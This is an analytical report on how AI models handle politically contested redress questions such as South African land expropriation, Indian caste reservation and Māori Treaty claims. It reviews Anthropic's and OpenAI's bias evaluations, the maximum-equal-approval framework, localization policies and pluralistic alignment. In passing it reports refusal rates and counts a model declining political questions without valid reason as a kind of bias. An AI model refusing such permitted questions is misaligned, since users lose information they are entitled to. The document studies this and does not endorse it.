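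Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, base their case more on trust. Drawing on studies of mediation, they argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides willing to use the same source. If each camp had its own model, they would lose a shared account of events, and every other dispute would become harder to settle. They accept that some models should be advocates and note that mediators with close ties to a conflict sometimes succeed, so neutrality is not the only way to earn trust. There is some evidence that neutrality helps. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors prompted models to be more neutral and found that more users trusted them.

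A model that informs people without steering them will still sometimes change their minds. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, points out that a developer could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but such a model would have to hide good evidence or even lie. A South African who believes the Expropriation Act is already in force should change that belief on learning that it is not. Supporters of even-handedness object to influence through omission, loaded wording or unequal effort.

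### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic tests for unequal effort by sending a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political positions. On land, one request might be for a persuasive essay in favour of taking farms without payment, and the other for an essay against it. The test set has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence.

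A second model then grades the responses on three measures. The main one is even-handedness, which requires similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence in both responses. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The other two measures are whether a response acknowledges opposing perspectives and whether the model refuses the request.

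In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Anthropic considers the differences among these four very small. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic could not give every model the same setup, so it ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt and the others with one. It found that system prompts noticeably affect the results.

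Scores for opposing perspectives were much lower. Opus 4.1 scored highest, and it acknowledged the other side in only 46% of its responses. A model can still score high for even-handedness by writing an excellent one-sided essay for each of two users, because the main measure compares what the two receive. This is fair to both users, but it does little to provide the shared source of information that Stray and colleagues want, since each may read only one side.

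The choice of grader also raises doubt, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers along with those of its competitors. Anthropic therefore repeated part of the grading with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet's verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Agreement between models shows that the method is consistent, but two models can miss the same problems. According to an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it, while Claude failed such pairs. On land or caste, a grader as lenient as GPT-5 could approve a model that argued the owner's case in full but, when asked for the claimant's case, said only that the issue was complex.

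Anthropic acknowledges that it tested mainly current US politics and did not assess international contexts. It used single exchanges instead of longer conversations, and it gave all pairs equal weight in its averages, so its headline scores do not show how any model handled affirmative action or reparations. The method could also miss factual errors about other countries. If a model told both a supporter and an opponent of expropriation that South Africa's new Act was in force, both essays would contain the same error, and a grader comparing their depth and quality might well call them even-handed.

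Even-handedness scores have risen since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the gain in even-handedness came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user.

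In October 2026 Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for three more models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial from a machine-run outlet, found no pair count, grader or margin of error for that figure. The outlet ran its own 36 pairs through Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a judge model from another company rated the two models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. A test this small cannot confirm 99%, since a model with a true rate anywhere from about 82% to 98% could plausibly pass 34 of 36 pairs. Models this close to the maximum can differ little on American topics, so harder or foreign topics would now be more informative.

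### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI grades single answers instead of pairs. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, which it took from US party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 then grades each answer for five kinds of bias, which are easy to picture in a dispute over redress:

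- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting a claimant's phrase "stolen land" in scare quotes;
- amplifying the user's slant, as when a question about "land grabs" gets an angrier answer than the question itself;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for only one;
- declining a political question without a valid reason.

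OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. On a bias scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on charged ones, most of all on charged liberal prompts.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, code and homework, and OpenAI says the low figure partly reflects how seldom people ask politically slanted questions. The estimate therefore doesn't measure how often answers about reparations show bias.

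The company began with American English but says that early results show the same kinds of bias in other regions, which it takes to suggest that the method works globally. That conclusion is premature. Models may well go wrong in the same five ways in India and New Zealand, but a grader can recognise lopsided coverage only if it knows which views are legitimate positions there. An answer on Māori land that spent half its length on the return of private farms would look balanced to a grader familiar with South Africa but odd to most New Zealanders.

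### Maximum equal approval

Both companies' headline scores depend on a model's judgement of what is fair. In his 2025 essay, Stray proposed asking people on each side instead. He argued that a model's answer on a controversial topic should be one that the same percentage of people on every side would say fairly includes their perspective, and that this percentage should be as high as possible. He calls this maximum equal approval and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

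Stray and colleagues later made the definition precise. Let *x* be a user's prompt and *y* a possible response. Let *s*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*) and *s*<sub>2</sub>(*x*, *y*) be the approval that the response gets from each of two opposing groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some responses are wasteful, because a different response would please one group more without pleasing the other less. The responses that remain after discarding those form the Pareto frontier, *P*(*x*). The neutral response, *y*\*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval:

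*y*\* = arg min<sub>*y* ∈ *P*(*x*)</sub> |*s*<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*) − *s*<sub>2</sub>(*x*, *y*)|

Here "arg min" means the response that minimizes the quantity after it. The definition needs the frontier because a useless answer that everyone disliked equally would otherwise count as perfectly neutral. It also needs the gap, since any answer on the frontier would otherwise do, including pure advocacy for one side.

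In theory, there is exactly one best level of equal approval. Along the frontier, one group's approval can rise only if the other's falls. If some responses favour each group, and small changes of wording shift approval gradually, the frontier must include a point where the two groups' approval is equal. It can't include two such points, because both groups would approve more of the higher one, so the lower one would not be on the frontier.

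Because a survey can test only a few responses, the rule for measuring the gap may affect the result. Suppose one response scores 0.90 and 0.60 with the two groups and another scores 0.59 and 0.61. Neither scores higher with both groups, so both are on the frontier. The formula selects the second, although the first group likes it far less and the second group barely prefers it. A rule that maximised the lower of the two scores would select the first. Stray and colleagues checked such alternatives and found that they made little difference in their data.

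The definition also does not require a left and a right. A person's side depends on their position on the issue, whatever party they support, so researchers could apply the definition to caste quotas without first deciding what counts as liberal in India.

### What Americans approved of

To test the idea, Stray and colleagues built PARETO, a dataset released in May 2026. For each of 20 disputed American policy issues, they took ten questions, ranging from strongly for to strongly against, from Reddit posts. Each of the 200 questions received eight answers of about 150 words, 1,600 in all. Five were the default responses of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer that condensed those two into paragraphs of equal length and ended with the trade-offs.

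The researchers recruited 7,434 people in the United States through an online survey platform. Each person stated a position on four issues and rated one response on each, without knowing which model had written it. Strong disagreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" counted as 0, a neutral reply as 0.5, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1. A score of 0.68 therefore means that the average rating was slightly below "agree", not that 68% of people approved.

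The following are Stray and colleagues' average scores across all 20 issues. The last two columns give the share of issues on which each response was on the frontier of those tested, and the share on which it was the neutral response.

| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
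| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |

Three of these rows show how the method works if one treats the averages as scores for a single question. The balanced answer and Grok's default both have a gap of 0.01, so they tie if equality is the only test. But the balanced answer scores 0.08 higher with each side, which puts Grok's default off the frontier. GPT's default stays on the frontier because the liberal side rates it above the balanced answer, 0.72 to 0.69, but the balanced answer wins because its gap is 0.01 and GPT's is 0.12.

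Grok's small average gap is also misleading because its default leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation, and these leans largely cancelled out. A person who asks about only one issue gets no benefit from an opposite lean on another.

The scores support an argument that Stray and colleagues take from Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. Users are in a similar position when they don't know which side a model will favour. On average, conservatives gave 0.74 to an argument for their own side and 0.47 to one for the other, and liberals gave 0.75 and 0.48. With an even chance of getting either argument, the expected score is between 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.68 or 0.69 for the balanced answer. Both groups therefore do better with balance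 unless they can be confident that the model will take their side.

That trade-off is worse on some issues than on others. When people received a balanced answer instead of one favoring their own side, conservatives' approval fell by 26 points on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14 points on moving police funding to social services. The researchers attribute these drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. People who feel that strongly have a good reason to switch to a partisan model, and then everyone would no longer share a source. But participants strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers, compared with 14% of the one-sided ones.

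Approval was closely related to trust in the AI and willingness to use it again, which supports the argument from trust. But people gave all these ratings within minutes of reading one short answer to a question somebody else had asked. The study cannot show whether they would still trust the model after a month, or after a disappointing answer about their own family's land.

### Affirmative action in the study

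Affirmative action was one of the 20 issues, but reparations and land restitution were not. Participants chose sides by saying whether they generally favoured or opposed "affirmative action programs for women and minorities", wording that American pollsters used between 1995 and 2000. One of the Reddit questions was "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

On affirmative action, as on every other issue, at least one response scored above 0.60 with both sides. Grok's default response leaned liberal, as people who favour affirmative action approved of the response more than opponents did. Grok had the smallest average lean of the five defaults, so someone choosing a model by its average would have expected no tilt here. Stray and colleagues show their other scores for affirmative action only as points on a chart.

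The result suggests that Americans who disagree about affirmative action can approve of the same answer to a question about it. It does not extend easily to India, because the survey question combines women with minorities and does not mention reserved places. An Indian who supports quotas for the Scheduled Castes but opposes the quota for economically weaker sections could not express both views in reply.

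Participants' written comments also suggest how answers about redress more generally might go wrong. Some criticised answers for attending to certain groups and neglecting others, and one person made this complaint about a defence of diversity programmes that focused on women. Others found it dehumanising when a model applied cost-benefit analysis to a moral question. A family whose grandparents lost a farm could easily react the same way to a paragraph about agricultural output. Answers to charged questions were also less popular than answers to neutral ones, and people who ask about land or caste often have strong feelings about it.

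### Approval and truth

People can approve of an answer that is false. Stray and colleagues reply that their method is for questions of value, and that most real controversies are at least partly about values. They also expect each side to catch the other's misleading claims, so a dishonest argument would lose approval from the people it was meant to mislead. They treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments to test.

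Judging an answer by whether both sides approve of it seems plausible when they have opposite interests in a fact, but it fails when they share a mistake. Many supporters and opponents of South Africa's Expropriation Act may mistakenly believe that it is already in operation, and both could approve of an answer that said so. One side may also resent a true statement, such as one about how much land was closed to Africans after 1913. If approval were the only test, a model could improve its score by leaving that statement out.

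A developer could avoid both problems by checking accuracy first and comparing approval only among the responses that pass. Anthropic's rules already treat accuracy as a separate requirement. The accuracy check makes the standard less democratic than it first appears, because somebody must decide which statements are settled facts, and people on one side may not trust whoever decides.

### More than two sides

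The 2021 vote on South Africa's constitution shows how a two-sided survey can mislead. The Democratic Alliance and the Economic Freedom Fighters both voted against an amendment to allow land expropriation without compensation, but for opposite reasons. If researchers asked South Africans whether they favoured the amendment, supporters of both parties would count as one side. Their average approval would reflect neither group's views, and a paragraph giving "the case against" would have to contradict itself or leave one party out.

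The formula can accommodate more groups, and Stray and colleagues suggest finding them from patterns in public opinion, though people also dispute which positions deserve inclusion. Each added perspective leaves less room for the others in a short answer and may reduce some readers' approval of the answer as a whole.

Nobody has yet run the study outside the United States, although its designers would like someone to. A South African version would need its own questions, and participants who answer in isiZulu and Afrikaans as well as English. Those participants might also favor a different answer from Indian or American participants, because each group would be judging by its own country's debate. Applying the rule of maximum equal approval everywhere could therefore produce different texts in different countries. A company that wants one text for every country would have to pool people from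 many countries or look for an answer that does acceptably well in each. No study has shown that such an answer exists for any question of redress.

### An answer to the sample question

The sample question, about returning land even if present owners are not paid, invites a verdict, and on this view the model should decline to give one while still answering properly. The study's recipe for a balanced answer would produce something like this:

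> People who agree that taking land under racial laws was wrong still disagree about who should pay to put it right. Supporters of returning land without paying its current owners argue that it still belongs to the families who lost it, because nobody can gain a good title from an unjust taking. They say that an honest buyer's complaint is against the seller or the state, and that requiring payment slows returns and makes victims help fund them through their taxes. Opponents argue that many current owners took no part in the wrong and bought their land under titles the state guaranteed, so the whole country should bear the cost. Some would return the land and pay the owner, while others would compensate the families and leave the owner in place. The choice depends on how much weight to give the original loss and how much to give a later honest purchase. The law differs between countries.

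The two middle paragraphs are the same length, and neither uses "stolen", "land grab" or "settler". The third paragraph has to cover both people who want the land returned and those who do not, because the question offers only one form of restitution to accept or reject. Nobody has asked South Africans or anyone else whether they would approve of this answer. A user in Auckland could read it without thinking a private farm was at risk, and one in Johannesburg would find both sides of a familiar argument. Neither would learn what their own country's law provides unless they asked again.

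## The case for fitting the answer to the user's country

Supporters of localization would fit the answer to the law, vocabulary or opinion of the user's country or community, so a question about land or quotas would get different replies in India, South Africa and New Zealand. A balanced summary of the arguments can satisfy both sides and still leave a reader in Johannesburg or Auckland ignorant of their own country's law, which these supporters consider a serious failure.

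Advocates of country-specific answers could point to an example in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave. When asked "Do you believe in affirmative action?", the model may reply that supporters want to level the playing field for groups that past inequality held back, while critics consider it discrimination by group identity. The reply mentions no country, which is defensible because the question doesn't either, but an Indian reader would learn nothing from it about constitutional quotas, the exclusion of better-off families or the dispute over dividing the Scheduled Caste quota.

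American categories can also bias an answer. A model that calls a Treaty settlement a racial preference repeats one side's argument in New Zealand. Defenders of the settlements say the Crown is compensating particular tribes for breaking an agreement with them, and that ancestry matters only as it does in any inheritance.

Supporters of localization also argue that peoples are entitled to settle such questions for themselves. The two main United Nations human rights covenants, both adopted in 1966, begin with the right of all peoples to self-determination. On this view, a developer in San Francisco has little standing to tell South Africans that their constitutional right to redress is a mistake, because it is South Africans who will pay for land reform, live with its effects on farming and vote for or against the politicians who run it.

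The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave this idea a philosophical basis in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), where he argued that a society is just when it distributes goods according to its members' shared understandings of what those goods mean. Land or public office can mean different things in different places, so no single formula will distribute them justly everywhere. Walzer accepted that even hierarchy could count as just in a caste village where everyone truly believed in it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a theory of justice should not count a caste system as just merely because it fits local traditions.

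Walzer could answer that the lowest castes may never have shared the belief, but this reply weakens the case for localization. People mostly ask models about redress where they disagree about it, and in those places a developer has no shared understanding to follow.

### Law, words, views and verdicts

A developer can localize the law a model reports, the words it uses, the range of views it presents, or the verdict it gives. The case for each is different, and it gets weaker from the first to the last.

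Reporting the wrong country's law is a mistake that even supporters of a single worldwide standard should want a model to avoid. The model should use the law of the country the question concerns, which may not be the user's own. A South African who asks about Māori claims needs New Zealand law. If the question doesn't name a country, the user's location is only a clue to which one is meant. The model also needs current information, since South Africa's president could bring the Expropriation Act into force at any time.

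Using local words prevents misunderstandings like the one over "reservation", but people within a country also disagree about which words to use. In 2018 India's broadcasting ministry, following a court direction, advised television channels to say "Scheduled Caste" instead of "Dalit". Many Dalits objected because they had chosen the name "Dalit" for themselves, while "Scheduled Caste" is an administrative label. A model that used the official term everywhere would be siding with the ministry. It could instead use "Scheduled Caste" for the legal category and "Dalit" for people who call themselves that.

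The range of views a model presents should differ between countries because the current disputes differ. An answer for a user in India should include the argument over quotas based on poverty, and one for a user in New Zealand should include the argument over whether settlements should leave private land alone. A developer might wrongly treat official policy as the limit of reasonable opinion. At Ihumātao in Auckland, protesters occupied land that the Crown had confiscated in 1863 and that a construction company later owned. The government bought it in 2020 for about NZ$30 million, outside the Treaty settlement process. A model that presented only the views consistent with settlement policy would have left out the protesters' views.

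A model that fitted its verdict to the user's country would tell users in one country that owners should lose land without compensation, and users in another that they should not, because most people in each country think so. The best argument for this is that a democratic decision deserves respect even from people who disagree with it. But respecting a decision means obeying it or not obstructing it, and does not require believing it was right. A model that always endorsed the national majority would also tell every dissenter that they were wrong, whatever their reasons.

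The same principle can support different conclusions in countries where the facts differ. New Zealanders have bought houses relying on a law that bars the Waitangi Tribunal from recommending the return of most private land. Someone who thinks states should keep such promises could more strongly favour compensating owners there than in a country that made no promise. A model can explain that reasoning without adopting it.

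### Ways to fit a model to a country

The easiest way to identify a user's country is to infer it from their language, location or earlier messages. Language is a poor guide, since people speak English in Johannesburg, Wellington, Mumbai and Kingston, and the language of a prompt can change the substance of an answer. Location misleads when people travel or route their connection through another country. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a version organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new text explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. It also adds a default on following relevant social norms, which leaves open whose norms are relevant when a community is divided. A model that is unsure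 can also state which country it is assuming, so that the user can correct it.

A country-specific system prompt gives the developer more control. It could tell the model that the Expropriation Act has not taken effect and that "reservation" means quotas in India, and staff could revise it the day a court ruled. But the developer could also use the prompt to tell the model to leave out an argument, and users would not normally see it. OpenAI promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

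Further training changes the model itself. The Indian company Sarvam AI made its OpenHathi model by training Meta's Llama 2 on additional Hindi text. Further training can improve a model's command of a language more than a prompt could, but the model learns the law as it stood when the training text was written, so developers have to retrain it or supply newer documents when the law changes.

The most expensive option is a separately built national model. India's government launched BharatGen in 2024, with the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay leading a group of universities. Its stated aims are to serve India's many languages in text and speech, train on Indian data and make the country less dependent on foreign technology. These aims don't determine how a model should answer a question about reservation, and a government that pays for a model may also try to influence its answers. OpenAI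 argues that few countries can build a leading model themselves and that most should adapt an existing one, a conclusion it would profit from. It is testing this approach in Estonia with a version of ChatGPT for students that follows the local curriculum.

### What OpenAI allows

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* set limits on localization in ChatGPT. ChatGPT may change its wording and tone from one country to the next, but not the substance or balance of the facts it gives. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must say in each affected response what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything added.

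These limits clearly permit local vocabulary and rule out a different verdict for each country, but they are harder to apply to law and to the range of views. An answer for Johannesburg might spend three sentences on section 25 and none on the US Fifth Amendment, while an American answer did the reverse. Both could be accurate but differ in substance. OpenAI would probably accept this, since its October 2025 Spec told models to answer moral questions with relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, without taking a stance. But the February policy also says that useful AI must reflect "cultural norms and values", and a norm about who deserves land would affect the substance of an answer as well as its tone.

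The Spec's rule on balance leaves a similar gap. Models were to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, so a view's share depends on where one measures acceptance. Returning private land has more support in South Africa than in New Zealand, so an answer balanced for one country would be unbalanced in the other, and an answer based on a worldwide average would suit neither.

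The limits also apply only to OpenAI's own consumer products. Businesses that build on its models may set a viewpoint, and in one example in the Spec, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action.

### What a model does when the setting is India

Telling a model that it is writing about India does not ensure that it will describe the country accurately. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to generate 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Odisha and Rajasthan. Half the prompts asked the model to mention the characters' caste where relevant. Some requests started afresh, while others showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. The researchers then compared the castes and religions in the stories with each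 state's population.

When each request started afresh, the model wrote far too often about the General castes, the groups outside the official categories for reservation. Their share of birth stories exceeded their share of the population by 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 in Uttar Pradesh. In death stories, the excess ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. The model also overrepresented Hindus in all four states.

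Asking for more variety worked unevenly. In Rajasthan and Odisha, a request for "another" birth story made the General castes too rare, while in Tamil Nadu and Uttar Pradesh they remained too common. In three of the four states, the model wrote too many Hindu stories whatever the researchers asked. Odisha's stories became more varied partly because the model called some characters "tribal" without naming a tribe. About 18% of the caste names in the Odisha stories did not exist, compared with about 2% in Uttar Pradesh.

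Seth and colleagues suggest that the model turns a modest majority in its training text into near-total dominance in its output, because it tends to pick the likeliest continuation each time. If so, adding more text about minorities would not be enough. They tested only one model, which newer ones have long since replaced, and its stories about weddings may not show how a model would answer questions about quotas. Their benchmark is also less reliable for some groups than for others, since India's 2011 census counted the Scheduled Castes and Tribes but not the Other Backward Classes. Still, the study shows how localization can fail. The stories had local rituals and place names, but a Dalit reader in Uttar Pradesh would seldom have found a family like their own in them.

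### Steering a model by India's constitution

Indian researchers have tried to build principles from their country's constitution into the way a model chooses its words. *A Multi-level Bias Elimination through a Decoding Approach with Knowledge Augmentation* (Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called AMBEDKAR, after the Dalit lawyer who led the drafting of the constitution. The method draws on Articles 14 to 17, which guarantee equality, forbid caste discrimination and abolish untouchability.

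The method uses two models and retrains only one of them. A small "draft" model proposes several likely next words. A second model, the verifier, has been trained on 10,000 questions and answers about the four articles. The verifier estimates how probable each proposed word is after the original prompt, and again after an altered prompt in which a key word has been replaced by its opposite, such as "peaceful" for "violent". If the probabilities are *p* and *q*, and *m* is their average, the method scores each word by its divergence:

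*D* = ½ *p* ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ *q* ln(*q*/*m*)

The method then picks the word with the lowest divergence, the one whose probability changes least when the prompt is altered. Suppose the prompt describes a candidate of unstated identity who feels "discriminated", and the altered version says "privileged". If the probability of "Dalit" falls from 0.40 to 0.05, its divergence is about 0.077. If the probability of "teacher" falls from 0.10 to 0.09, its divergence is about 0.0001, so the method writes "teacher".

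To test the method, the researchers collected Indian news sentences that mentioned one of six religions or 136 castes, and hid the group's name. This gave them about 29,000 prompts for religion and 17,000 for caste. Models rewrote each passage and filled in the missing name, and the researchers counted how often a model recovered the original name. They treat a high rate as a sign of bias.

With GPT-2 Large as the draft model and a Llama model as the verifier, the method lowered the average rate for religion by 26 percentage points and the rate for caste by 15. With two GPT-2 models, the rate fell by 18 points for religion and 23 for caste. The gains were smaller for OpenHathi, the Hindi model, whose six religion scores fell by about 13 points on average. Generating each word took about 6% longer. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so these results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

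The measure itself is a bigger problem for questions about redress. One test sentence has a blank for the name of a community in Uttar Pradesh that is protesting against a cut in job quotas. A model that fills in "Dalit", the correct answer, scores 100% for bias, and one that wrongly fills in "Muslim" scores zero. Some of the completions that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues criticise are plainly prejudiced, such as one calling Brahmins naturally more intelligent. But they also object when a model writes "Dalits" in a sentence about village barbers who refuse to cut certain people's hair. That sentence describes discrimination, and nobody can remedy it without saying who suffers it. In their example of success, a candidate who felt discriminated against is replaced by a teacher who observes that identity can influence public engagement, which removes the complaint as well as the caste.

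The researchers note in their appendix that Articles 15 and 16 also permit reservation. A method that rewards text for ignoring caste is therefore closer to the colour-blind reading of the US Constitution than to India's reservation system. The researchers acknowledge that a selective set of training questions could favour one interpretation of the constitution over others.

The constitution may also contribute less to the results than the method's name suggests. In the caste tests, the average rate began at 0.54. Training the verifier on the articles lowered it to 0.40, comparing original and altered prompts without any constitutional training lowered it to 0.31, and doing both lowered it to 0.15. Comparing prompts, which would work the same way under any constitution, was therefore enough to produce more than half of the total improvement.

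Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest that other countries could substitute their own legal texts. In South Africa, someone would first have to decide how to divide the training between section 25's protection of property and its promise of redress, and South Africans are still arguing in court about how to balance the two.

### People and claims that do not fit one country

Millions of people live outside the country whose history concerns them. In 2020 a California agency sued the technology company Cisco, alleging that managers had discriminated against an engineer because he was Dalit. If an engineer in that position asked a chatbot whether reservation, the Indian term for quotas, was fair, a model that relied on location might describe Native American land. The user's words and earlier messages would be better evidence of which country the question was about. The model could explain India's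 quotas and add that California has none based on caste.

Indigenous nations pose a deeper problem, because the argument from self-determination applies to peoples, and some peoples have no state. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, including interest, for the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the United States had taken from the Sioux in breach of a treaty. The Sioux nations have refused the money because they want the land. A model that fitted its answer to the United States could report that the law had provided a remedy. If peoples may decide what counts as redress, the answer should also include the refusal, wherever the user lives.

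Giving a different verdict in each country seems absurd when the claim is between states. A model could tell users in Kingston that Britain owes reparations for slavery and users in London that it does not, and satisfy most people in each city. Jamaican and British officials preparing for the same negotiation would then get opposite advice from the same model. Because the claim involves both countries, both officials need the same account of international law and of the two governments' positions, though each may need different terms explained.

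National opinion can also underrepresent the views of the people with the most at stake. Māori made up about 18% of New Zealand's population in the 2023 census, and white people made up about 7% of South Africa's in 2022. If a model gave each view space in proportion to its national support, it could give too little to the case for returning Māori land or the case for paying white farmers. Constitutions and treaties often protect minorities because majorities can outvote them. A developer who fits the range of views to a country needs to include the main positions within the affected groups, even when few other citizens share them.

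Sometimes the law itself is unjust. A model that endorsed South African law in 1960 would have endorsed the removals that restitution now tries to repair. In India today, under a 1950 order as later amended, only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists can belong to the Scheduled Castes. Dalit Christians and Muslims therefore cannot claim the places reserved for those castes, though some qualify as Other Backward Classes. Many of them say that conversion did not end the discrimination against them. A model should tell a Dalit Christian plainly that the rule excludes them, but citing the rule does not answer their complaint that it is unjust. Local data can repeat the exclusion. The AMBEDKAR dataset lists castes among Hindus, Muslims, Buddhists, Jains and Sikhs but not among Christians, on the ground that caste divisions are relatively limited among Christians.

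### From Johannesburg and from Wellington

The most defensible form of localization changes the law, the words and the range of views but leaves the verdict to the user. If someone in Johannesburg asks in December 2026 whether land taken under past racial laws should be returned, even if present owners are not paid, the model might answer:

> I'm assuming you mean South Africa. The constitution gives people who lost property under racial laws after 19 June 1913 a right to its return or other fair redress. Whether the present owner must be paid is a separate question. The state has paid for land in the restitution programme. The Expropriation Act of 2024 says that paying nothing may be fair in some cases, but it is not yet in force and opponents are challenging it in court. Some South Africans say that paying owners makes the public buy back stolen land and slows its return. Others say that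 people who bought in good faith should not bear the cost of the state's wrongs, or fear that weaker property rights would also hurt the beneficiaries of land reform. Some support returning land but want the state to keep paying for it.

The same question from Wellington needs a different answer:

> I'm assuming you mean New Zealand, where most claims concern breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi. The Crown provides the redress, usually an apology, money and some of its own land. The Waitangi Tribunal generally cannot recommend returning private land, except for certain land that once belonged to state enterprises and carries a warning on its title. The Crown would compensate the owners of that land. Taking private land without payment is not part of the settlement process. People disagree about whether the limit on returning private land is fair. Some Māori argue that money cannot replace a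 particular place and that a later sale did not make a confiscation just. Others accept the limit because the Crown, not the present owner, broke the Treaty, and taking homes would create new grievances. Some New Zealanders think settlements already go too far, while others think they return only a small part of what Māori lost.

Both answers state which country the model has assumed without taking a side, but they omit how other countries handle similar disputes. A New Zealander who thinks it unjust to exempt private land would not learn that South Africa's restitution programme includes private farms, and a South African would not learn that New Zealand has negotiated large settlements while exempting most private land. People often come to see their own law as a choice by learning what other countries do, so a model that localizes its answers should still offer the comparison.

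## The case for showing the range of views people hold

The localized answers for Johannesburg and Wellington each reported a few local opinions, which somebody had to choose. Supporters of pluralistic alignment, which means building models to reflect many people's differing values instead of one averaged view, want developers to choose by finding out what people think. They particularly object to averaging. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual training methods fit a model to the average preference and so treat disagreement as noise. On redress, the average may be a position that hardly anyone holds. If half a country wants land returned without payment and the other half wants owners to get the full market price, the average is half the market price, which might satisfy nobody.

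### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question that has no single correct one. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable model faithfully represents whatever view the user requests. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as the members of some population would.

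Asked the sample question, about returning land even if present owners are not paid, an Overton-pluralistic model might give a South African six positions:

- return the land and pay the owner nothing;
- return the land and have the state pay the owner the market price;
- return the land and pay the owner less than that, depending on how they acquired it;
- leave the owner in place and compensate the family in money;
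- put all land in the custody of the state, whoever lost it;
- end restitution and help poor people of every background instead.

A two-sided summary would have to fold several of these into one camp or leave them out.

A user could ask a steerable model how a land claimants' association or a follower of Robert Nozick would answer, which would help a student preparing for a debate or a lawyer anticipating the other side. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can flatten people into stereotypes. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to October 2026, propose a check for this. Suppose 70% of a group favours returning land without payment. By default the model takes that side in 50% of its answers, a gap of 20 points. When asked to answer as a member of the group, it takes that side 95% of the time, a gap of 25 points. Subtracting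 the new gap from the old gives 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05. The negative result means that steering made the model less faithful to the group's views, even though its answers moved in the right direction.

Under the distributional form, if 40% of South Africans wanted the state to pay landowners the market price, the model would give that answer in about 40% of conversations. This helps researchers test a survey before paying to run it. It is a poor default because each user would get one opinion at random and might take it for the model's considered view.

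Matching the views of a whole population can also hide large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall 50% right. If option A were support for land restitution, and the groups were land claimants at 80% and landowners at 20%, the model would portray most claimants as opposing restitution and most landowners as supporting it.

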